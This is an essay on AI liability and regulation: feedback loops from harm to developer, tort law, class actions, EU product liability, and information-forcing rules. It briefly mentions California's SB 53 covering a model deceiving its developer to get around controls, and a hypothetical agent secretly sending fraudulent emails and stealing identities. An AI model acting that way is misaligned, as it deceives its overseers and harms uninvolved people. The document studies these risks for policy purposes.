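# How regulation can make AI developers answer for harms that never reach court

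## How harm from AI in use reaches the developer, or fails to

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do harm that nobody foresaw before release. A chatbot may give bad medical advice, a hiring tool may mark down good candidates, and a coding assistant may write programs with security holes. Testing catches some of these problems, but many depend on who uses a system and for what. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, lists security flaws, misuse and ethical failures among the risks that may show only after release. What happens next depends on whether the company that built the system learns of the harm and whether it faces any consequences. Both usually happen with cars and kitchen appliances, if slowly, but not with some harms from AI.

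The developer builds the AI model or system, and the deployer puts it to use with customers or the public. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. When a hospital buys software that predicts which patients will get sepsis, the software company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) reviewed the 962 entries then in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws mainly on press reports, and found that one organisation was both developer and deployer in almost 45% of them. When the two are separate organisations, news of a harm reaches the deployer first, if it reaches anyone, and still has to get from there to the developer.

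### The six links

In a feedback loop, people notice a harm, trace it to a product and tell someone who can act, which leads the maker to change the product. The loop has six steps, and brake failure in a car normally goes through all of them.

1. Harm occurs. The driver presses the pedal, and the car stops too late.
2. Someone notices. The driver does, at once, and so does anyone the car hits.
3. Someone traces the harm to a product. A mechanic takes off the wheel and finds a faulty caliper, the clamp that presses the brake pads against the disc.
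4. The information reaches someone who can act. The garage tells the manufacturer, or the driver complains to a road safety regulator.
5. A lesson or a cost reaches the developer, here the carmaker. Its engineers learn which part fails, and the company pays for repairs and perhaps for injuries.
6. The product changes. The company recalls the cars and fits a better part.

In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a caliper fault that could lengthen stopping distances or make a driver lose control. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses that recall to explain an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the sale. Because an injured pedestrian did not buy the car, the injury does little to lower what buyers will pay, and the carmaker has too little reason to prevent it unless a court or a regulator makes the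 company pay for it.

At the fifth link, a developer can receive learning feedback, which tells it what went wrong, and incentive feedback, which penalises it for not fixing the problem. The broken caliper in the mechanic's hand is learning feedback, and the repair bill is incentive feedback. A company can easily get one without the other. A fine for a bad outcome that nobody can explain gives it a reason to act but no idea what to do, while a careful bug report from a stranger identifies the problem but gives it no reason to spend money on a fix. Learning feedback also has a wider reach, because a penalty normally requires somebody to have defined the offence first. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a system for reporting adverse events can reveal new sources of risk without regulators having to specify beforehand which harms to watch for.

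A developer that reports a fault gives evidence to anyone who might fine or sue it, so the heavier the penalty for what it reports, the stronger its reason to keep quiet or avoid looking for faults. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, accept that companies may expose themselves to liability if they open the logs of their deployed systems to outsiders, and think that researchers' access will probably require some legal protection. But if there were no penalties, a company that knew exactly what was wrong might still find it cheaper to leave the product alone. Anyone who designs a reporting rule therefore has to decide how far to reduce penalties to encourage honest reporting.

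### Diffuse harm

Brake failure is an easy case because the harm is large, sudden and concentrated on a few people. Harm is diffuse when it is small for each person, visible only in statistics, or borne by a group with no single victim.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt describes how a programmer accepts flawed code from a coding assistant and builds it into a product. The people who later use that product bear most of the harm, though they never used the assistant and may not know it exists. Each of them loses little, but the total may be very large. Kolt compares this to carbon emissions.

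Richards and colleagues discuss a sepsis prediction tool whose harm was visible only in statistics. In hospital use, it made errors at a significantly higher rate than its developer had advertised. Even a good tool misses some cases, so a doctor whose patient deteriorates without an alert cannot tell from that patient whether the tool is bad. Someone has to count the misses over many patients to find out.

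As an example of harm with no single victim, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that YouTube's recommendation system showed videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. If there was any harm, it was to public life, and it is hard to name anyone whom a recommendation injured. Paeth and colleagues, who edit the database, call such harm "potentially unobservable at the individual level".

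Diffuse harm and externalities often go together, but they are separate ideas. A harm is diffuse if it is spread across many people, whereas whether it is an externality depends on who bears it. The injured pedestrian suffers an externality that is not diffuse.

### A chatbot that leaves its users slightly lonelier

A chatbot might leave each of its millions of users a little lonelier, but even the first link, from use to harm, is uncertain. The most direct evidence on everyday assistants comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for which the researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants. About half, chosen at random, stopped for two weeks, and the rest stopped for one day as a comparison. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group (a standard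 deviation measures how much people typically differ), even though 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Mood did not measurably improve. About 26% of the comparison group dropped out, against 14% of the two-week group, which makes such a small result less secure, though the researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for the dropouts.

Other studies have mixed results. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 439 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, twice about a year apart. Those who kept up heavy social use reported lower well-being, and less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had 981 people chat with ChatGPT daily for four weeks and found that the heaviest users ended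 up lonelier. But lonely people may chat more, and the study had no group without a chatbot. By contrast, a 21-day trial with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found that daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness compared with playing word games. A small average effect is plausible but unproven.

If the effect is real, hardly anyone would notice it. Assuming loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.1 standard deviations means that a random person from the less lonely group has about a 53% chance of being less lonely than a random person from the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Among people who had just spent two weeks without AI, 42% of written answers described little or no change in their social lives. The developer's automatic monitors would miss the effect too, because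 they screen for dangerous or prohibited content, and no single conversation about a recipe contains any. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, acknowledge that developers and deployers may be unable to detect diffuse effects. They say detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected, but people won't report an effect they haven't noticed.

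Tracing the harm is no easier, because a lonely user may also have moved city or lost a partner, and nobody can say how that person would have felt without the chatbot. A randomised trial can measure the effect on a group, which is why research on this kind of harm compares groups. But Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 addresses of AI assistants at once, so their finding applies to AI assistants in general, not to any one company's product.

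The fourth link is stronger. The studies are public, and OpenAI staff co-wrote the four-week one with researchers at MIT. Its results could also guide design, since at equal levels of use, people who spoke to the chatbot ended up less lonely than people who typed, though this advantage faded with heavy use. So developers do get some feedback they can learn from. But the harm doesn't cost them revenue, since users who do not notice a harm do not cancel their subscriptions over it. Zhao and colleagues would like assistants to actively support contact between people, but such a design might well reduce the time people spend with the product, so the sixth link depends on the developer's goodwill.

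Most of this harm falls on lonely users who are the developer's own customers, so it is not an externality. These users could take the harm into account if they knew about it. The rest falls on relatives and colleagues, who miss conversations they would otherwise have had with the user. In the trial, some participants who were cut off from AI asked family members for recipes instead.

### Customers, reputation, lawsuits and regulators

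When a product causes harm, the consequences usually reach its maker through customers, reputation, lawsuits and regulators. Askell and colleagues argue that AI companies face much the same pressures as other companies, though weaker ones.

Customers tend to fail at the second link. They cannot inspect a neural network any more than an airline passenger can inspect the flight software, so they cannot pay less for a risky one. When they do notice a problem, their report may get lost at the fourth link. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), researchers watched how participants tried to respond to various scenarios. Participants readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for unhelpful answers, but some who were given a potentially harmful answer ignored the buttons and searched the menus for a way to report it, or wanted to tell the chatbot itself.

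User ratings can also mislead developers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, or made moral judgements and personal decisions for the user. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations on which users had sent feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users may want to defer to a machine. Still, developers train models partly on human preferences, and a developer that followed these ratings would make its product worse by responding to user feedback.

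Reputational pressure depends on press coverage, and the press prefers surprising events to slow ones, so diffuse harm drops out at the second link. The fifth link also looks weak, even when there is a story. Editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged 163 reports as responses to incidents, and Richards and colleagues judged only five of them to be official, proactive statements by a developer or deployer. In those five, the companies promised improvement but did not explain what they had learned. In the sepsis case, a spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could tailor the model to their own practice, which shifted the question of responsibility to the hospitals. Companies may learn more in private than they publish, and the database is not a fair sample of incidents, so these counts are evidence only about public accountability.

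Lawsuits tend not to make developers answer for harm, because a claimant has to show which AI system caused which loss, and a person who has lost very little has no reason to try.

The fourth link is the weak point for regulators, because they mostly know what others tell them. Strauss and colleagues point out that the companies hold the user logs, internal incident reports and safety measurements, and have commercial reasons to play down their contents. They also classified research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and found that only 4% of papers from five leading companies covered high-stakes deployment issues such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. The figure for six universities was 6%, so commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation; academics also have little access to the data.

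AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser, weaken the third and fourth links further. In an example from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), the company that runs one agent cannot see what happens after that agent passes a malicious prompt to an agent run by someone else. An investigator reconstructing such a case would need the three categories of information in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025): activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Developers and deployers would have to keep these records and hand them over.

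### Incidents and near misses

Most reporting rules cover incidents, which are events in which harm occurred or a control failed, as the rule defines it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident. The AI Incident Database's editors give the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, where only circumstances prevented a crash.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. Wei and Heim, who study the design of AI reporting systems, count events that "did or could have caused harm", so their definition includes near misses. Sidhu and colleagues compared the legal definitions. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers cases where a model deceives its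 developer to get around the developer's controls and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm that one model spreads over many people as a problem that is still open. The legal definitions start from an event at a particular time, such as a death, a breakdown or a deception. Slight loneliness among millions of users has no date and no moment when a control failed. A developer could therefore report every incident and near miss covered by a rule based on these definitions without having to mention that loneliness.

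## Deciding which harms can be left to the courts

A person can sue over a harm that no reporting rule mentions. Tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, puts a general duty on everyone to take reasonable care not to hurt others or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that AI developers already owe that duty. Anyone designing new rules therefore needs to know which harms the courts can deal with on their own.

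### How a lawsuit gives feedback

In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2008) explains why strict liability leads a company to take the best level of care. The company spends x on care, and p(x), the chance of an accident, falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, the average cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this total. Under strict liability the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so its own average cost is also x + p(x)h, and it has a financial interest in choosing that level of care.

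Under a negligence rule, the company pays damages only if its care fell below a standard that the court sets. It will meet a well-chosen standard, because that costs less than paying them. But the court has to work out how careful the company was and how careful it should have been, which is hard when experts disagree about how to make a product safe.

A company can also learn from the claims brought against it. Victims often know about a harm before any official does, and the prospect of compensation gives them a reason to come forward. In American courts, they can demand the company's internal documents as well.

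Whether liability deters harm depends on victims suing and on the company having the money to pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, accounts for both problems. If a company spends x on safety, p(x) is the chance of an accident, h is the harm it would cause, q is the chance that a victim sues and y is what the company owns, then the company minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y). It acts as if the harm were only q times h, or q times its assets if those are smaller. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 million dollars and would reduce expected harm by 5 million. A company that always pays for the harm it does will buy the safeguard, but a company that pays for one harm in ten will not, because the safeguard would save it only 500,000 dollars.

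### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

1. Who knows more about the risk, the company or the regulator? A regulator that cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which asks too much of the safer ones and too little of the more dangerous ones. Liability leaves the decision to the company, which is an advantage if the company knows more.
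2. Could the company pay for all the harm it might do? Beyond the point of bankruptcy, extra harm costs it nothing.
3. Could the company escape suit? It may do so if the harm is hard to trace or falls on many people.
4. What would each system cost to run? Regulation costs money all the time, whereas liability costs money mainly after harm occurs. But lawsuits are expensive. Estimates that Shavell cites put the legal and other costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

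In the 1983 model, regulation alone is best if the chance of a lawsuit is low enough or the company's assets are small enough, and liability then adds nothing. If every victim would sue and the company could always pay, liability alone is best. In between, using both works better than using either alone, and the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads riskier companies to exceed it.

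A rule-maker can therefore begin by asking whether the developer would be sued and could pay. If the developer clearly would not be sued or could not pay, the harm needs regulation, however little the regulator knows. Otherwise, the rule-maker can use the questions about knowledge and cost to help decide how much to leave to the courts.

### Four AI harms

| Harm | Who knows most about the risk? | Can the developer pay? | Would it face suit? | Is a claim worth its cost? | Suitable approach |
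|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A death linked to a chatbot | The developer | Usually | Often, if relatives find the conversations | Yes | Courts, backed by regulation |
| A defamatory output | The developer | Usually | Only if the victim hears of it | Only if people believed it | Courts for serious cases |
| A biased screening tool | Developer and employers each know part | Usually | Rarely, unless applicants sue together | For a group, yes | Both |
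| A small shift in the opinions of millions | Nobody, until someone runs a study | Nobody has priced the harm | No | There is no claim | Regulation |

Deaths are the harms best suited to the courts, because the loss is large, the family knows of it, and saved conversations show which product was involved. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another family's claim that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping their daughter alive. These are allegations, and a suicide in particular has many possible causes.

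In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide go ahead, and accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement costs the developer money, but it gives other developers no ruling on what the defendant should have done. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable tort claims settle and that the rest can take years.

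Defamation victims are harder to find, because a chatbot gives its answer privately to whoever asked. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters could show neither fault nor damage. A person who lost a job over such an answer would have a much stronger case, but would probably not know to sue unless the employer mentioned the chatbot.

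The leading case on screening tools is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's recruitment software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people with similar age discrimination claims join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed. That November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge to break up the group. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. It added that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each customer configures the disputed features for itself. The separation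 of developer from deployer may therefore defeat the claim in two ways, by blurring who is responsible and by making the applicants' cases too different to try together.

Courts can do almost nothing about a small shift in opinions. No voter can show what they would otherwise have believed, and tort law does not compensate people for a changed opinion. Even Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants much stronger liability for AI, writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could bring a tort suit over election interference or misinformation, though he doubts that these risks are large.

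### Naming, blaming and claiming

Whether a developer is sued depends on a long series of steps, most of which happen before anyone speaks to a lawyer. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, call these steps naming (realising that an experience was an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible for it) and claiming (asking them for a remedy). If they refuse, there is a dispute.

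Felstiner and colleagues give the example of asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. They named the injury when they came to see their condition as a problem, and blamed someone when they held the employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible. According to Felstiner and colleagues, only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most of the rest drop out at the early stages.

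Many AI harms also never get as far as a legal claim. A rejected applicant who sees only a polite email has no reason to suspect the software. A person who notices a loss may be unable to tell what caused it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system.

A claimant who gets that far has to prove causation. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski lists reasons why this is hard. AI systems are opaque, their programmers often could not have foreseen the particular harm, and a claimant needs costly experts to explain what happened. Statistical harm adds another difficulty. If pollution raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 110, each patient has about a 9% chance of being one of the extra ten. Civil courts usually require each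 patient to prove that the pollution more likely than not caused their cancer, so the polluter could escape all 110 claims even though everyone agrees that it caused ten cancers. Job applicants would face the same problem if a hiring tool wrongly rejected a few more people than a human recruiter would.

American federal courts also require standing, which means the claimant must have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for this, because theirs were the only reports the agency had sent to other businesses. On that reasoning, a developer that keeps a false and damaging profile of someone may owe that person nothing until somebody else sees it.

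Customers may have given up the right to sue in court, because many consumer contracts require disputes to go to a private arbitrator and forbid customers to combine their claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in tax on a phone it advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal law protected the company's ban on group claims, although California's courts treated such bans as unfair. These clauses generally do not bind people who never accepted the terms, such as users of an app that someone else built with a coding assistant.

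The last barrier is the cost of suing. Shavell imagines a precaution that costs a hundredth of the harm it would certainly prevent. If the harm to each victim is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues, and the company has no reason to take the precaution.

### An 80-million-dollar harm that costs 8,000 dollars

Suppose a fault in an AI shopping assistant makes 10 million users overpay by $8 each, for a total harm of $80 million. Only 10% of users notice, 20% of those trace the loss to the assistant, 1% of those make a claim, and 50% of the claimants win.

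| Stage | Share who get this far from the stage before | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 8 dollars | | 10,000,000 |
| Notice the loss | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| Trace it to the assistant | 20% | 200,000 |
| Make a claim | 1% | 2,000 |
| Win | 50% | 1,000 |

The developer pays 1,000 people 8 dollars each. Excluding legal fees, that is 8,000 dollars, or one ten-thousandth of the harm. If a repair would cost 800,000 dollars, a hundredth of the harm, the developer still saves 792,000 dollars by not making it. The developer also learns little from the claims, since 2,000 complaints among 10 million users could easily look like ordinary mistakes.

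When injurers often escape paying, Shavell's remedy is to multiply the damages by 1/q, where q is the chance that the developer pays for any given loss. In this case, each person who won in court would get $80,000 for an $8 loss. American courts rarely allow punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) of more than nine times that loss. The court would also need to know how many people lost money without noticing in order to choose the right multiple, and nobody has collected that information.

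A class action changes the result far more. One person, or a few, can sue for everyone in the same position, so only one person has to notice the loss, trace it and find a lawyer. If all 10 million users are in the class and the suit has an even chance of winning, the developer faces an expected bill of 40 million dollars, which is 5,000 times as much. The repair now costs less than the expected bill.

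Group claims deter developers less when people have to join them, as they do in age discrimination claims like those against Workday. If 1% of the 10 million users joined, the expected bill would be 400,000 dollars, and the developer would again save money by leaving the fault in place. A settlement that pays only people who fill in a form can have a similar effect if the developer keeps the unclaimed money.

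Class actions are unavailable in several situations that are common with AI. The contract may forbid them, or the court may find that the users' cases differ too much, as Workday argues about its customers' settings. In US federal court, every member of the class also needs standing to recover damages. In the European Union, approved consumer organisations have been able to sue for groups since 2023, but member states decide whether people are included automatically or have to opt in. If nobody has noticed the harm, nobody will bring a case unless a public agency investigates.

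Felstiner and colleagues would caution that merely making it cheaper to go to court helps people who have already named their injury and blamed someone for it. Those people may already be better off than others who were harmed. In the shopping example, cheaper courts would not help the 9 million people who did not notice the harm.

### What the new European rules cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is making some claims easier to prove. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Software, including AI, counts as a product, and a manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not at fault. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown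 to be likely. The directive also drops a rule that excluded property damage below 500 euros.

But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files, not discrimination or purely financial loss. It may therefore help the family of someone who died after using a chatbot, but it will not help a rejected job applicant or a shopper who overpaid by 8 dollars.

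A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped the applicant. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it later did. Claims over discrimination now depend on the national laws that the directive would have supplemented.

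### The case for stronger liability

Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that liability suits AI because people disagree deeply about the risks. Lawmakers have to agree on how dangerous the technology is before they can write a safety rule, but they can impose liability without agreeing, because a developer that turns out to do little harm pays little. Developers also know more than regulators about how to make their systems safer, and liability gives them a continuing reason to use that knowledge, even where no rule requires it.

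Weil thinks negligence law is too weak for this. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed standard safety practices and to leave aside whether it should have released the system at all. Strict liability would make the company weigh that question itself.

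A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, shows how this might work. If a user told an AI agent to start a profitable internet business and the agent secretly sent fraudulent emails and stole people's identities, the victims would currently have to prove that the developer left out a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims showed instead that the agent's conduct would be a tort had a human done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen it.

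For catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. If there were 1,000 such cases for every catastrophe, damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only ten they would fall far short. Someone must also be injured in these smaller cases, because a near miss that hurts no one gives nobody a claim.

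Other proposals would remove particular barriers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, combines strict liability with class actions, a ban on forced arbitration and six years to sue after discovering the injury. Another from the institute (2026) would settle in state law that the most advanced AI models are products.

Some scholars would limit strict liability to certain harms. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI regardless of fault. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) want different rules for different uses and harms. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability across the board.

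For diffuse harm, the choice between strict liability and negligence matters less than this debate suggests. Even if every claimant in the shopping example won under strict liability, the developer would pay only 16,000 dollars instead of 8,000. Class actions and a ban on forced arbitration would do much more to hold developers liable, but only for harms that somebody notices and courts recognise as injuries.

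### What regulation loses without lawsuits

If courts cannot deal with a harm, regulation is the obvious alternative, and van der Merwe and colleagues would choose it over tort law if forced to pick. Kaminski warns that this choice would give up some of tort law's benefits. She studied laws and proposals, including a draft of the EU's AI Act, that require companies to assess and reduce risks, mostly before harm occurs. In her view, they lack tort law's feedback loops, in which a lawsuit brings a harm to light after release and its outcome can prompt a regulator to change the rules. A lawsuit also gives the injured person a hearing and perhaps compensation. The laws she studied largely fail to provide either, so a company could comply fully and never hear from the people its product harmed.

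Kaminski adds that risk regulation works best on harms that someone can measure, and tends to overlook the rest. Courts and regulators may therefore both miss diffuse harms, since courts need an identifiable victim and regulators need something they can measure. Regulators can try to replace the missing feedback by revising their rules as they learn, but Kaminski fears that the industry would then gain too much influence over them. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort law gives some protection against this, because a company would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

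A lawmaker can keep both regulation and lawsuits, but should say so in the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked patients' claims under state law. Where the legislature has not ruled out lawsuits, regulation can make them easier to win, because courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. But Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits also gives developers another reason not to look into risks.

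## Using information-forcing rules to make developers investigate

If a developer chooses not to investigate a risk, there may never be evidence of the harm, because outsiders seldom have the data or money to study it themselves. An information-forcing rule gives the party best placed to know about a risk a reason to investigate it and disclose what it finds.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

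In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (1997) described how American courts required people who developed cancer after exposure to a chemical to produce research showing that the chemical could cause it. Science could not answer some of the questions, partly because researchers cannot ethically test suspected poisons on people. But the courts also left victims to supply the basic laboratory and animal studies that the manufacturer could have done. No toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market, so a manufacturer that tested nothing was hard to sue, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

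A manufacturer that ran tests risked giving claimants the proof they lacked if the results were bad, and good results did not reliably protect it. Some courts rejected claims about dangers that the best available testing would have missed, but others allowed them, and claimants could usually choose where to sue.

Regulators can discourage research too. According to *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004), an American company that volunteers evidence of its own pollution is more likely to face fines and new restrictions than to be rewarded. Most environmental laws do not require companies to study the effects of their pollution. Companies with a lot at stake may also pay to discredit other people's research.

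In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan applies the argument to developers of the most advanced AI models. A record of careful testing can help a developer show that it took reasonable care. But it may also help a claimant prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying in AI because most of the expertise and the newest systems are inside the companies, so the public depends on those companies to discover the risks.

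Lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting known faults in writing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a legal guide that warns of engineers emailing their supervisors about a design fault, creating evidence for a later lawsuit. The paper also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which Ford's internal documents about the fuel tank of its Pinto car helped the claimants win.

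None of this proves that AI developers avoid research because of the law. Chemical companies might have skipped many tests anyway, since testing costs money and few buyers asked for it. AI developers also sometimes publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI staff co-wrote the four-week study of chatbots and loneliness, and Anthropic researchers published the work on how Claude can distort users' beliefs. But the companies chose those questions, and nobody outside them knows which studies they decided not to run.

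### Two meanings of "information-forcing"

Lawyers call two kinds of rule "information-forcing". Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to publish specified information, whatever it shows. A penalty default is a rule designed to be unwelcome, which applies unless the regulated party produces information or a better arrangement.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" in 1989 for certain rules of contract law. Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier's delay left a mill without a working crankshaft and the owner sued for the lost profits. The court refused to award them because the carrier had not known that so much depended on the delivery. This rule gives a customer who could suffer unusually large losses a reason to tell the carrier about them beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. If the carrier were liable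 for such losses even without being told, the customer could say nothing and leave the carrier with the risk.

Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, extends the idea from contracts to regulation, where it works in five steps.

1. The legislature sets a harsh rule that applies automatically.
2. It also says what a company must show to escape that rule.
3. The company compares the cost of the harsh rule with the cost of investigating and fixing the problem.
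4. If escape is cheaper, the company reveals what it knows or does new research, and proposes an alternative.
5. If the regulator accepts the alternative, it replaces the harsh rule. Otherwise the harsh rule stays in force, and the regulator does not have to prove that the product is dangerous.

In contract cases, the customer already has the information and only has to reveal it. Karkkainen points out that regulators often need information that nobody has yet but that the company could produce most easily. Likewise, nobody yet has information about much of the harm that AI causes in use, and the developer could produce it most easily.

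A disclosure duty can turn into a penalty default by accident. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to publish a detailed impact statement before any project that would significantly affect the environment. The Act was meant to improve projects through the published information and the resulting political pressure. But the statements were so slow and expensive to prepare that agencies began redesigning projects to keep the effects below "significant", which let them skip the statement. Karkkainen thinks this often helped the environment. But agencies made the changes without the full study that the law envisaged, and nobody had to check afterwards whether the changes worked. A lawmaker who wants information as well as better behaviour has to let people avoid the full duty only if they provide that information.

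In a reply to a critic, Ayres noted that in the model he built with Gertner, small differences in the cost of negotiating around a default rule can change which rule is best. A default that works for a company with a legal department may only penalize a company that lacks one.

### Proposition 65

Karkkainen's leading example is Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986. A business with at least ten employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before it exposes anyone to a chemical that the state lists as a cause of cancer or reproductive harm. A violation can cost up to 2,500 dollars a day, and both officials and members of the public can sue.

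A business doesn't have to give a warning if it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk, which for cancer means no more than one extra case among 100,000 people exposed for life. The business bears the burden of proof. When campaigners sued dentists over the mercury in fillings, a California court held that the dentists had to prove the risk was insignificant, even though the campaigners had offered no evidence of harm.

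The uncertainty is worst for a company whose factory releases a listed chemical into the air. The company may not know who breathes the chemical, how much they breathe or whether they saw a notice in the newspaper. A jury could later decide that the notice reached too few people.

A business doesn't need to give a warning if it keeps exposure below a level that a state agency has set as insignificant. The agency needs data on toxicity and exposure to set that limit, so the industry has a reason to supply them. Under ordinary chemical regulation, by contrast, a company gains from delay because it can keep using a chemical until the regulator proves it is dangerous.

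California set nearly 300 limits in this way without a legal challenge. One review panel said that, by federal standards, this amounted to "100 years of progress". Manufacturers also took lead out of taps, crystal glass and the foil on wine bottles to avoid putting warnings on them. David Roe, who helped write Proposition 65, credits it with an 85% fall in airborne emissions of carcinogens in California between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally. Other pollution rules changed over the same period, so the law may explain only part of the difference, and the limits are better evidence that it brought out information.

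The weakness is that a business can often put up a warning without investigating anything. If customers ignore the warning, posting it costs the business much less than a toxicity study. Warnings have spread across California, and in 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had failed to justify omitting one about the cancer risk from acrylamide, which forms when beans are roasted. The state exempted coffee the following year. An AI rule with the same loophole would produce more notices that chatbots make mistakes. Developers already have a reason to display those, since OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim.

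### The hammer in hazardous waste law

A penalty default can also push a slow regulator to act. By 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had spent years failing to write standards for the disposal of hazardous waste. Congress then set dates after which it would be illegal to put each category of untreated waste in the ground. Companies could continue only if they treated the waste to standards that the EPA had not yet written. Lawyers call this kind of deadline a statutory hammer.

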